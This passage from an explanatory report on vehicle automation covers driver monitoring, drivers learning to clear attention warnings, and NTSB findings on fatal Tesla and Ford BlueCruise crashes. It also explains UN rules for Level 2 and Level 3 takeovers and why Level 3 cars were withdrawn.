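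Wood contrasts such "will-extending" systems, which carry out a person's decision, with "will-offloading" systems, to which people hand over the decision. His main example of offloading is software that recommends targets to an officer. The officer is in the loop, since he or she approves every strike, but may simply defer to the software. A weapon that nobody can recall may therefore carry out a more deliberate human decision than one that needs an officer's approval for each strike.

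The ResQu measure gives a human share of 0 for a weapon acting on its own, because the machine's variables fully determine the weapon's behaviour, even though a person chose those variables. To count that person's contribution, one would have to treat the choice of limits as a separate decision and measure how much of it came from the person.

People can also leave the choice of a weapon's limits to a machine. An officer who studies the area, knows the weapon's weaknesses and restricts it to one valley for 20 minutes has made a decision. An officer who accepts the same limits because planning software suggested them shows the same automation bias as people who approve single strikes, but at an earlier stage, where one mistake can affect every attack that follows.

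## Keeping a supervising driver attentive

Supervised driving holds the driver's attention so poorly that manufacturers add a driver monitoring system, which uses sensors and software to estimate whether drivers are attentive and warn them if they seem not to be. These warnings clearly change what drivers do, but it is much less certain that they leave drivers ready to notice a stopped car and brake for it.

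### What the sensors measure

The oldest method uses a sensor that measures torque, the twisting force a driver's hands apply to the steering wheel. Some newer cars have a sensor in the rim that detects a hand's touch even if the hand applies no force. Neither sensor can detect where the driver is looking, but a camera can do so roughly. In the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E, a camera on the steering column follows the driver's head and eyes. Software assigns each glance to a zone, such as the windshield, the central screen or the footwell, and counts only glances at the windshield as attentive.

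| Sensor | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Steering torque | Force on the wheel | A hand resting lightly; eyes on a phone; a weight hung on the wheel |
| Touch | A hand on the rim | Eyes on a phone; an object that imitates a hand |
| Camera | Direction of the head and eyes | A phone held in line with the road; a driver who looks at the road while thinking about something else |

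A camera is a clear improvement, because a driver who isn't looking at the road can't see a hazard on it. But drivers may look at a hazard and do nothing. In a test-track experiment by Victor and colleagues (2018), 76 drivers supervised a car that drove almost perfectly for about half an hour and then failed to avoid an obstacle in its lane. Twenty-one of them hit it even though they were looking at it, so a camera that measures only gaze would not have warned them. They apparently expected the car to avoid it.

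Ford's camera system detects only distraction, not drowsiness or drunkenness. According to the NTSB, a separate Ford feature detects drowsiness from variations in how the driver steers. It therefore doesn't work while the car is steering, which is when the driver has the least to keep them awake.

### From a warning to a stop

If the driver of the Mach-E looks away from the road for five continuous seconds, the car shows a warning on the instrument panel, usually with a chime. If the driver doesn't look back, it adds a continuous sound and a vibration. Finally it brakes to about 6 mph, or to a complete stop if it cannot detect the lane markings. In the mode that requires hands on the wheel, the car gives its first warning after detecting no steering force for 15 seconds.

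The 2020 version of Tesla's Autopilot that IIHS tested with volunteers relied on steering torque alone. It showed a message and a flashing blue light, which the driver could clear by turning the wheel slightly or touching a control. If the driver did neither, it gave a series of louder and more visible alarms, slowed the car to a stop, and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

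The later steps have different purposes. Slowing down limits the harm if a driver has fainted or fallen asleep, though a car that stops in a motorway lane is also a hazard. The lock-out is a penalty that gives drivers who want to keep using the system a reason to respond to the early warnings. But it only encourages them to do whatever clears the warning, which may not require paying attention.

### What drivers do over a month

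In a 2020 study, IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used in-car cameras to observe ten people driving a Volvo S90 in ordinary traffic for a month. At the start, the drivers were about as attentive with Pilot Assist, the car's partial automation system, as without it. By the end, they were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement while using it, such as handling a phone, and 17 times as likely to have both hands off the wheel. IIHS recalculated these figures after finding errors in how the researchers had coded the video. With ten drivers, the exact multiples are uncertain, but the change was large.

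IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes two further studies. In one, 29 people drove the same model of Volvo for four weeks, in three groups with different versions of the software. All three groups ate, groomed themselves or used electronic devices more often with Pilot Assist than without it. Two groups did so more in the second half of the month. The third group, whose cars had an updated attention reminder, showed no such increase, but was distracted more than 30% of the time from the start. For that group, the researchers had also recruited people who drove more on highways, so the difference may have nothing to do with the reminder.

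In the other study, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. They drove a little over 12,000 miles on Autopilot and set off 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. They usually responded within about three seconds. Only 72 warnings escalated, and 16 of those ended in a lock-out, 12 of them for the same driver.

Between the first week and the fourth, the number of first warnings per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while the number that escalated fell by 64%. The drivers had become less attentive, although the fall in escalations alone would suggest the opposite. They had learned, in the words of IIHS's David Harkey, that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds". Video showed that, in the seconds around each warning, they increasingly looked away, did other things and took both hands off the wheel, and that they let go of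 the wheel again sooner once the warning stopped.

Drivers in these studies chose when to switch the automation on, and they may have done so on quiet stretches of road, where they would have been more willing to pick up a phone anyway. That could explain part of the difference between driving with and without automation, but it doesn't easily explain why the same people grew less attentive over a few weeks.

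Newer research suggests that better automated steering makes drivers less attentive. The NTSB cites a 2025 study by Reagan and colleagues in which drivers took on considerably more other tasks with a later system than with an earlier one from the same manufacturer. The later system steered for longer without interruption. This is what one would expect from the earlier research on complacency. Owners' beliefs also depend on the system they have. The NTSB describes a survey by Mueller and colleagues in which the share of owners comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12% for one manufacturer to 52% for another, though none of the cars could drive themselves.

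### Whether supervised driving prevents crashes

Drivers' inattention would matter less if partial automation prevented enough crashes to make up for it. IIHS compared Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017 that had partial automation with the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features, such as automatic emergency braking. After allowing for differences such as headlight quality, it found no lower crash rate in the cars with partial automation. Field tests have suggested that adaptive cruise control may have some safety benefit on its own, but an analysis of insurance claims that IIHS cited in 2020 found no similar benefit from adding lane centring. IIHS's sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), carries out such analyses.

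These comparisons show whether a car had the feature, but not whether it was on at the time of the crash. Suppose drivers used it for a tenth of their driving and it halved the crashes during that time. If crashes were otherwise spread evenly, the total would fall by only 5%, and a study could easily miss that. The systems were also older than those now on sale. The evidence does not support the claim that partial automation makes driving much safer, though these limits mean it cannot rule out a modest benefit. It also does not show that partial automation causes more crashes overall.

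Tesla's own figures are weak support for that claim because they compare different roads, crashes and cars. For the third quarter of 2025, Tesla reported one crash for every 6.36 million miles with Autopilot on, one per 993,000 miles in its cars without Autopilot, and one per 702,000 miles for US drivers in general. People use Autopilot mostly on motorways, where there are far fewer crashes per mile than in towns. Tesla counts crashes in which an airbag or similar restraint deployed, while the national figure also includes milder crashes reported to the police. Tesla's cars are also newer than the average US car. A fair test would compare Teslas with and without Autopilot on the same roads, in similar traffic and with similar drivers.

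Ford has announced that drivers have covered a billion hands-free miles with BlueCruise, as Dnistran reports in *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*. The total shows how widely people use the system, but no one can judge its safety from that without a reliable count of crashes, which Ford doesn't have. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash after two weeks, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of another fatal crash after a month, when the NTSB called.

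US regulators require manufacturers to report serious crashes if partial automation was in use at any point in the 30 seconds before. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 and Ford 35. Tesla's reports made up about 85% of the total, but this does not show that its cars were the most dangerous, because manufacturers differ in how they learn of crashes. Tesla's cars transmit crash data automatically, which is how the company learned of 83% of the crashes it reported. Ford's system does not transmit whether an airbag deployed. The NTSB concludes that the database probably misses many crashes. Europe has no common database of such crashes, according to the Hungarian motoring site Vezess.

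### Tesla from Autopilot to FSD

The first known fatal crash with partial automation happened near Williston, Florida, in May 2016. A Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove into the side of a truck crossing the highway, and neither the car nor its driver braked. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds of that time, yet it kept steering.

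In March 2018, a Model X in Mountain View, California, steered out of its lane and into a concrete barrier while its driver had a game running on his phone. In March 2019, a Model 3 in Delray Beach, Florida, drove under a crossing truck, much as the car in Williston had. In both cases, the NTSB found that the driver had relied too much on the automation and stopped paying attention.

After Williston, the NTSB asked Tesla and five other manufacturers to find a better way than steering torque to tell whether a driver is engaged, and to prevent people from using their systems on roads they weren't designed for. The second change would have mattered in both truck crashes, because Autopilot's designers had not intended it for roads with cross traffic. The NTSB can only make recommendations. It judged the other five manufacturers' responses on driver monitoring acceptable, but not Tesla's.

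NHTSA, which can order recalls, investigated Autopilot for more than two years and concluded that its safeguards might not be enough to prevent misuse. In December 2023, Tesla therefore recalled about two million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States. The recall was an over-the-air software update that made the warnings more prominent, added checks when drivers switched on automatic steering away from motorways, and suspended drivers from using it if they repeatedly failed to pay attention.

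When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse seemed to have played a part. It immediately opened another into whether the recall had worked, because updated cars were still crashing. It was also concerned that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

Tesla began using a cabin camera to check drivers' attention in 2021. In 2024, it stopped asking drivers using its more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised) or FSD, to nudge the wheel if the camera could see that they were watching the road. This was probably an improvement, because the torque sensor often warned people for the wrong reason. In the study of 14 Tesla drivers, about half the warnings came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel. But in December 2025, Elon Musk said that a new version would let drivers text,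 depending on the surrounding traffic. Texting while driving is illegal in most US states, and a monitor that allows it loses much of the advantage of having a camera.

FSD, despite its name, is a Level 2 system, though it follows a route through city streets as well as motorways. NHTSA has opened two investigations into it:

- **Poor visibility.** This began in October 2024, after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or dust. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis, usually the last stage before a recall, according to Infostart's *Bajban a Tesla önvezető álmai* (2026). It now covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, and about 3.2 million cars.
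- **Traffic violations.** NHTSA opened this in October 2025, for about 2.9 million cars, after 58 reports of FSD breaking traffic laws, for example by running red lights or driving into oncoming lanes. One thing it is examining is whether drivers had enough warning or time to intervene.

According to Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, NHTSA found in its investigation into poor visibility that FSD did not detect that its cameras' view had degraded and did not alert drivers until just before impact. In several cases, it lost track of the car ahead or never detected it. Tesla says a software update would have affected about a third of the crashes, but NHTSA is not convinced that Tesla's updates have solved the problem. Drivers can see fog or glare but cannot tell how well the cameras are working, so even an attentive driver may intervene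 too late.

Outsiders have trouble judging the newer crashes because many of the records are redacted. Nearly all of the 55 documents on NHTSA's page about the visibility investigation were either completely redacted or Tesla's requests for redaction. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a crash in New Jersey that killed a man. Tesla's data show that driver assistance was on, but the details are redacted. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes the same problem with other records.

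Knowing that a system was on during a crash isn't enough to establish what caused it. In Texas, a Tesla ran into a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the NTSB found the driver had overridden the automation by pressing the accelerator all the way down. In that case, it might have been safer for the supervising driver to do nothing. Because the records are redacted, no one outside Tesla and NHTSA can separate such crashes from those in which the car made the mistake.

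### Ford BlueCruise

Ford had already done much of what the NTSB had asked of other manufacturers. BlueCruise tracks the driver's eyes, and its hands-free mode works only on motorways that Ford has approved. The driver can also adjust the steering without switching the system off. Consumer ratings placed BlueCruise among the better systems. The two fatal crashes of 2024 are therefore a good test of how well such safeguards work.

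#### San Antonio

In San Antonio, where the Ford hit a stopped Honda, the driver had received two warnings to look at the road, 29 and 8 seconds before the impact. He must have looked back both times, because looking at the road clears the warning. In the last five seconds, as the car travelled about 167 metres, he looked at the central screen for 1.4 seconds, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.6, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.0, and the road for the final 0.2. He told the police that he saw "a black thing, and that's about all."

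The monitoring system rated him as attentive throughout those five seconds, with medium to high confidence. Its timer allowed five seconds of looking away, but restarted whenever he looked at the road for as little as 0.2 seconds. In principle, a driver could repeatedly look away for 4.8 seconds and back for 0.2, and so spend 96% of the trip not watching the road without getting a warning.

The NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of roughly the last 30 seconds. Euro NCAP, the European car-rating programme, asks for a warning once short glances away add up to 10 seconds in any 30, and restarts the count only after the driver has watched the road for two seconds. Such a rule might have triggered another warning, but the surviving data don't show whether he watched the road for two seconds between the warnings he did get, which would have restarted the count. He had already had two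 warnings in half a minute, and a third might have prompted only another brief glance at the road.

The driver was supervising a car that had little chance of stopping by itself. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control is designed not to slow down for vehicles that its sensors have never detected moving. At long range, the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and Ford did not want its cars to brake suddenly for no reason. The choice is defensible, but Ford allowed hands-free driving up to 80 mph. Between those speeds, the driver had to brake for stopped vehicles himself, and the owner's manual did not mention this.

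#### Philadelphia

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E was travelling at 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Mach-E hit the Elantra while one of the two men was standing beside the cars and the other was getting out, and both men died. The Mach-E's driver, who was 23, was drunk, and cannabis may have impaired her further.

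In this case the camera recorded the driver as looking ahead for all of the last five seconds before the crash. An image from two seconds before the crash also showed her holding a rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. To test whether it could have been a phone, investigators put a man of similar height in another Mach-E, matched his position to the image, and had him look at a phone held in the same place. The system classified his gaze as directed at the windshield every time. It measured the direction of his eyes correctly but could not detect the phone in the way. The driver was also drunk, a problem that better gaze monitoring would not have solved, and the NTSB repeated its call for new cars to detect drunk drivers.

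#### What the NTSB recommended

The NTSB blamed both crashes mainly on the drivers, who had relied too much on the automation, but it also criticised how Ford had designed the system. Drivers could switch off automatic emergency braking and keep using BlueCruise. The feature that keeps the car near the speed limit was optional, and drivers could set it to allow 20 mph over the limit. Hands-free mode also stayed available in work zones. With hands on the wheel, BlueCruise worked at up to 113 mph, far above the speeds its emergency braking could be expected to handle.

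It made six new recommendations. It asked Ford to:

- warn drivers about short glances that add up over time, distinguish a look at the road from a look at a phone in front of it, and time the warnings to keep eyes off the road for as little time as possible;
- keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is on, and limit speeding.

It asked NHTSA to require all new cars with partial automation to have similar monitoring, to record what the automation was doing before a crash, and to notify their manufacturer of serious crashes. It also asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines on designing such systems, including ways to keep drivers engaged through the design itself.

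Ford replied that it would seriously consider the recommendations and pointed out that the investigation had found no defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise (Skores, 2026, *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). That is true but not very reassuring, because it means the system was working as designed when three people died.

Better emergency braking, which doesn't depend on where the driver is looking, might have saved more lives than better monitoring. The NTSB calculated that if the San Antonio car had started to brake hard 146 feet before the Honda, it would have hit the Honda at about 39 mph instead of 74. In one study of rear-end crashes, the estimated risk of serious or fatal injury was about 76% at the higher speed and under 1% at the lower. Under a US standard that applies to most new cars from September 2029, emergency braking must prevent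 a collision with a stopped car at up to 62 mph and must at least activate at up to 90 mph.

### The UN and European rules

Outside the United States, many countries approve cars under rules agreed at the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). UN Regulation 171, which came into force on 22 September 2024, covers Level 2 systems, which it calls driver control assistance systems. The car must monitor whether the driver is engaged and prompt them to hold the wheel or watch the road if they aren't doing so. If the driver doesn't respond, the warnings escalate, and eventually the car must stop itself.

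The original rules did not allow the car to begin a manoeuvre, such as overtaking, on its own initiative. In January 2026, a UNECE working party adopted a draft that would allow this. On motorways, the car could decide to overtake while the driver's hands were off the wheel. On other roads, including city streets, the car could also begin manoeuvres itself, but the driver would have to hold the wheel. The working party sent the draft to UNECE's vehicle-rules forum for a vote in June 2026. Norway welcomed the draft's stricter requirements for driver monitoring but objected that the wider permissions might bring these systems too close to automated driving, according to the minutes on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations.

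The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a Brussels road-safety organisation, makes a similar objection in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026). It calls the technology risky and notes that the industry has nicknamed it "Level 2++". Although the label describes the car's growing abilities, the driver remains legally responsible, as Vezess points out, for a crash or traffic offence even when the car began the manoeuvre.

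The change also makes the driver's task harder in a way the monitoring rules may not address. Drivers who choose to overtake have usually already looked in the mirror and judged the gap, but when the system starts the manoeuvre, they have to do both afterwards and in less time. Onnasch and colleagues warned about this shift to automation that chooses actions. Their evidence is limited, but it gives regulators a reason to ask for trials with drivers who have used such a system for weeks before allowing it on every kind of road.

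Other proposals would extend hands-free driving further. One from April 2026, in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), would let cars omit the request for hands on the wheel at up to 130 km/h on "highway-like" roads. A definition proposed in May requires at least two lanes, a speed limit of 80 km/h or more, a barrier or other physical separation between directions, and no junctions or crossings at road level. This would exclude the kind of road on which the Tesla drivers in Williston and Delray Beach died, but not Interstate 10 or Interstate 95, where the danger was a stationary car.

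A separate European Union rule on distraction applies to cars with or without automation. New models have needed an advanced driver distraction warning system since July 2024, and all new cars since July 2026. *EU mandates driver distraction alerts in new cars* (Shu, 2026) describes how this has made driver-facing cameras standard in one of the world's largest car markets. At 50 km/h or more, the system must warn a driver who has looked down, for example at a phone, for about 3.5 seconds. Between 20 and 50 km/h, it must do so after 6 seconds.

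This is stricter than the five seconds Ford allowed at motorway speed. But a limit on single long looks would not by itself have caught the driver in San Antonio during his last five seconds, because none of his looks at the screen lasted longer than 1.6 seconds. The rule may help supervised driving mainly because every new car in Europe now has hardware that can measure patterns of glances, and regulators could later require manufacturers to use it for that.

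### False alarms, annoyance and privacy

A monitor that warned drivers sooner could catch more distraction, but it would also warn more attentive drivers. Suppose, hypothetically, that a driver is dangerously distracted in 20 of every 1,000 minutes, and that the monitor detects 90% of those minutes but wrongly warns the driver in 5% of the others. It gives 18 correct warnings and 49 false ones, so nearly three quarters of its warnings are false. Halving the false-alarm rate would still leave more false warnings than correct ones. The problem arises whenever attentive driving is much more common than dangerous distraction.

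Drivers who receive mostly false warnings will reasonably learn to clear them without thinking. This may be part of what happened to the Tesla drivers, who already had a hand on the wheel when half of their warnings came. A better system would measure something closer to attention and vary the warning threshold with the danger. A glance at the mirror or over the shoulder should not count as distraction, and a car could reasonably require more attention at 75 mph in a work zone than in a slow queue. BlueCruise did not adapt its warnings in this way.

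Strict monitoring may also annoy drivers so much that they switch the automation off. Manufacturers have a commercial reason to fear this, but it is a weak safety argument against strict monitoring of supervised driving. If partial automation doesn't measurably reduce crashes, little safety is lost when an annoyed driver goes back to steering by hand. Annoyance is a stronger objection to the European warnings during manual driving, because a driver who covers the camera or learns to ignore the chime loses a protection without any benefit in return.

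Loss of privacy is a more serious drawback, since the camera points at the driver's face for the whole trip. Insurers, employers, police and advertisers could use a record of where the driver looks. European law limits this by requiring distraction warning systems to process the data inside the car, keep no more than they need and give none of it to third parties. Ford, by contrast, required drivers to agree to share data before they could first use BlueCruise, though owners could opt out later. One of its programmes transmitted whether the driver was looking at the road.

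Investigators also need some of this information. Neither the NTSB nor the police could have established that BlueCruise was on in either crash without Ford's help and a special tool. But most of the information they lacked in San Antonio was about the car, such as whether its sensors had detected the Honda. A crash recorder could keep that and the times of any warnings without storing a picture of anyone's face.

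## Returning control to a driver who was allowed to look away

In conditional automation (Level 3), drivers may read or watch a film, so nobody can expect them to notice that the car is about to fail. The car has to recognise its own limits early enough to call the driver back. Suppose such a car is driving itself along a motorway while the person behind the wheel answers an email on a phone, and there are road works ahead. The takeover goes roughly like this:

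1. The car detects that it is approaching something it cannot handle.
2. It gives a takeover request, for example with a chime, a symbol and a vibration.
3. The driver looks up.
4. The driver works out how fast the car is going, what is around it and what is about to happen.
5. The driver puts down the phone, takes the wheel and finds the pedals.
6. The driver steers or brakes, and the automation switches off.
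7. Over the next several seconds, the driver's steering and use of the mirrors return to normal.

Steps 4 and 5 overlap, and a driver can take the wheel before understanding the traffic. Reaching for the wheel is a familiar movement, while understanding the traffic requires looking in several directions and judging what each vehicle will do. A driver who swerves before checking the mirror has taken over quickly but may hit a car in the next lane.

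### How long a takeover takes

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They defined takeover time as the interval between the request, or the event that called for a response, and the driver's first braking, steering or button press. This interval ends at step 6 in the list above. The average was 2.72 seconds, but averages for different groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

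Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same study:

| Condition | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the car reaches its limit | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| A visual task with nothing in the hands | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
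| A request by sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic and the type of signal each come from five or fewer studies. The effect of holding a device is better supported, and it suggests that watching a film on a fixed screen is safer than watching it on a handheld phone. Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect of age.

A short takeover time is a poor design target, because drivers who have more time to take over use it, often to check the mirrors or sit up properly. Several of the studies found that drivers with little time responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard.

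A driver's first takeover on a real road probably takes longer than these averages. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through more than one condition, and practice makes people faster. Nearly all the studies used simulators, and the averages leave out drivers who never responded. Zhang and colleagues warn that their analysis cannot show how much time is safe, because crashes depend on the slowest drivers.

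The spread of takeover times matters more than the average. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied non-emergency takeovers. According to Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, their 26 drivers travelled at 70 mph in a simulator and needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. At that speed, a car covers about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds. Drivers busy with another task took longer to respond, and their times varied more. Eriksson and Stanton want designers to allow for the whole range.

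Those drivers had no reason to hurry, and an alarm would presumably have made the slowest ones faster. But many real takeovers, such as one before a motorway exit, aren't urgent either, and in those cases the car can signal the driver earlier with little downside.

### Driving badly after taking over

Drivers can take much longer to regain steady steering than to make their first response. In a simulator experiment, Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014) switched off the automation either at regular intervals or after drivers had looked away from the road for some time. Drivers steered more steadily when the switch was predictable, but in both cases they needed about 35 to 40 seconds to settle into a stable position in the lane. A car at 130 km/h would travel about 1.3 to 1.4 km in that time. Vogelpohl and colleagues (2018) found that distracted drivers first checked the mirror and the speedometer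 up to five seconds later than people who had been driving manually.

How dangerous this period is depends on the road. Slightly unsteady steering does little harm on an empty motorway. But if the car hands over because the lanes narrow at road works, the driver has to handle the hardest stretch of road in the half minute when they drive worst. Designers can make this easier by having the car request the takeover well before the road works and slow down in the meantime.

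### UN Regulation 157

The main international rule for Level 3 cars covers automated lane keeping systems. It came into force in January 2021, at first for speeds up to 60 km/h. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), the current version, allows up to 130 km/h. The road must be closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier or other separation between the two directions of traffic. Above 60 km/h, the car must also be able to change lanes by itself if it has to stop because the driver has not taken over.

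#### Ten seconds at 130 km/h

If the driver does not respond to a takeover request, the car normally begins a stopping manoeuvre, which the regulation calls a minimum risk manoeuvre. It must wait at least 10 seconds before doing so, and must make the request more insistent after 4 seconds at the latest. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 36.1 metres every second:

| At 130 km/h | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
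| Average takeover in Zhang and colleagues' analysis | 2.7 s | 98 m |
| Minimum range of the car's forward sensors | 4.2 s | 150 m |
| From the request to the earliest normal start of the stopping manoeuvre | 10 s | 361 m |
| From there to a standstill, braking at 4 m/s² | 9 s | 163 m |

The car travels more than twice its required sensor range in 10 seconds. If it first detects a stopped lorry at 150 metres, it cannot give the driver 10 seconds to respond. The regulation therefore requires the system to handle such emergencies itself. The system must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle from any speed at which it operates, and must keep driving while it waits for the driver to take over.

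The required sensor range follows from this. Braking at 5 m/s², a car needs *v*²/2*a* = 36.1²/10, or about 130 metres, to stop from 130 km/h. That leaves about 20 metres, or just over half a second, for the system to react. No driver who was reading could react that quickly. By contrast, the adaptive cruise control on the Ford in San Antonio was not meant to slow down for stopped vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 mph.

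Takeover requests are for limits that leave more time. If a limit is known in advance, such as the end of the motorway, the car must issue the request early enough to stop before the limit if the driver doesn't respond. At a steady 130 km/h, this takes at least 524 metres, made up of 361 metres for the driver to respond and 163 metres to stop. If the limit could not have been known in advance, as with missing lane markings or sudden heavy rain, the car must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem.

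Drivers may not get the full 10 seconds, because the stopping manoeuvre may begin at once after a severe failure of the car or the system. Most people can take the wheel within 10 seconds, but judging by Merat's evidence, they may not be driving normally by then.

#### The stopping manoeuvre

If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car turns on its hazard lights and slows down, normally at no more than 4 m/s². It should stop wherever the risk is lowest, which may be the hard shoulder or, if it can't get there, its own lane. The driver can take over at any point before it stops. Afterwards the system stays off until someone restarts the car, which gives drivers a reason to respond.

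Eriksson and Stanton's slowest driver took 25.7 seconds to take back control, which would have been too late if the car had begun to brake after 10 seconds. From 70 mph, it would have stopped after about 18 seconds in total.

#### Checking that somebody is available

A car that lets the driver look away cannot use gaze alone, the way a Level 2 monitor does, to judge whether the driver is available. It must request a takeover if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt. It must also detect at least two signs within the last 30 seconds that the driver is available, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the car's controls. If it detects fewer than two, it warns the driver immediately, and requests a takeover if the warning goes on for 15 seconds.

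If a driver fell asleep just after giving the last sign of being awake, the car could therefore take 30 seconds to issue a warning, another 15 to request a takeover, and another 10 to begin stopping. At 130 km/h, it would travel about 2 km in that time. This is acceptable only because the car is supposed to drive safely by itself in the meantime. The signs show that someone in the driver's seat is awake, but not how quickly that person could understand the traffic.

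Under the handover rules, when a driver responds to a request to take over by holding the wheel, the system may switch off only if it also detects that the driver is attentive, for example because the driver is mainly looking at the road. The driver can also override the system by steering firmly enough. Once the driver has control, the system must not switch to lane centring or another form of continuous assistance, so that the driver does not wrongly think the car is still steering. Emergency braking stays on.

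The regulation requires films and other entertainment on the car's built-in screens to stop as soon as the takeover request begins. It doesn't cover a phone in the driver's hand, which is a weakness because Zhang and colleagues found that holding a device was among the things that delayed drivers most.

#### What the car records

The car must record when the system switches on and off, each takeover request and its reason, how the driver took over, and any emergency manoeuvre, stopping manoeuvre, serious failure or collision. Investigators must be able to read these data through a standard port, so they should not need a special tool, as they did for the Ford crashes. The times need only be accurate to within a second, which is enough to show whether a driver had roughly 10 seconds to take over, but the record must preserve the order of events that happened close together. The record does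 not measure how well the person drove after taking over, which is what researchers most need to know.

#### The newer UN rules

In June 2026, a UN forum adopted broader rules for automated driving, which also cover vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show that their system drives at least as well as a competent human. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) would exempt lane-keeping systems from Regulation 157 if they already have approval under the new rules, so future Level 3 cars could be approved under either set of rules. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the international motoring federation FIA, sensibly notes of such cars that their technical ability to drive does not ensure that an ordinary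 owner will know how to use them safely.

### The cars that came and went

Honda leased 100 Level 3 cars in Japan in 2021. Mercedes began selling Drive Pilot in Germany in May 2022, and BMW followed with Personal Pilot L3 in 2024. In 2026, both German makers dropped these systems from their updated flagship cars.

| System | Where it worked | Late 2026 | Reported reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes Drive Pilot | German motorways up to 95 km/h; parts of California and Nevada up to 40 mph | Gone from the updated S-Class and EQS | Weak demand, high production costs |
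| BMW Personal Pilot L3 | German motorways up to 60 km/h | Gone from the updated 7 Series | Too little demand to make a profit |
| Stellantis AutoDrive | Never went on sale | Shelved | Costs, technical problems, uncertain demand |

The American version of Drive Pilot worked only in clear daylight, and owners paid $2,500 a year for it on top of the price of the equipment, as Jacobs reports in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*. Mercedes had ended its contract with Luminar, which supplied the laser sensor. Jörg Burzer, Mercedes's technology chief, now says that Drive Pilot came too early and worked in too few conditions to be useful enough to customers. Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz* adds that Mercedes is still working on a version for speeds up to 130 km/h but has given no date.

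BMW's research chief, Joachim Post, said in March 2026 that demand was not yet high enough for Level 3 to make money. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) also attributes the slow uptake of Level 3 to liability, which falls on the manufacturer while the system is driving, and to slow changes in national law. Only a few countries, among them Germany, Croatia and the Czech Republic, had made the legal changes needed to use the UN rules on their roads. Stellantis declared its system ready in February 2025 but never put it on the market, according to *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 快科技.

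Private buyers in Europe and the United States therefore seem to have no new Level 3 car to buy in late 2026. China permitted two Level 3 models, from Changan and BAIC, in December 2025, but only for trials by fleet operators on particular roads.

None of the makers' reasons concerns drivers who failed to take over. This is mildly reassuring, but few people bought these systems and those who did used them mostly in slow traffic, so the record contains very little evidence about takeovers at 130 km/h. The need for longer-range sensors at higher speeds probably added to the cost. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so raising the limit from 95 to 130 km/h increases the required sensor range from about 83 to 150 metres.

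The replacements are cheaper and work on more roads. DonanımHaber's *Mercedes’in ardından BMW de Level 3 otonom sürüşten vazgeçiyor* expected BMW's new package to cost about €1,450, compared with €6,000 for the old system. The new package allows hands-free driving at up to 130 km/h, but the driver must watch the road all the time. With the old system, a BMW owner could answer email in a 60 km/h queue. The change makes commercial sense, but it gives drivers back the duty they perform worst, which is supervising the car.

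### Doing without the driver

#### Skipping the level

A manufacturer could avoid the takeover problem by going straight from supervised driving to driverless operation. *Autonome Auto-Zukunft*, in the trade magazine Autohaus, describes a similar split in the market, with German makers leaving Level 3 for now while driverless taxis spread. Mercedes expects to sell private cars with Level 4 only after 2030.

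Skipping Level 3 is safer only if the cars people use instead are safer. Until Level 4 cars are available, drivers will use Level 2 cars, which may fail without warning. A Level 3 car that can handle emergencies by itself requires less from its driver. The case for skipping Level 3 is stronger if cars would rely on the driver's quick response to avoid a crash, but Regulation 157 does not allow such cars.

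#### A stop that needs nobody

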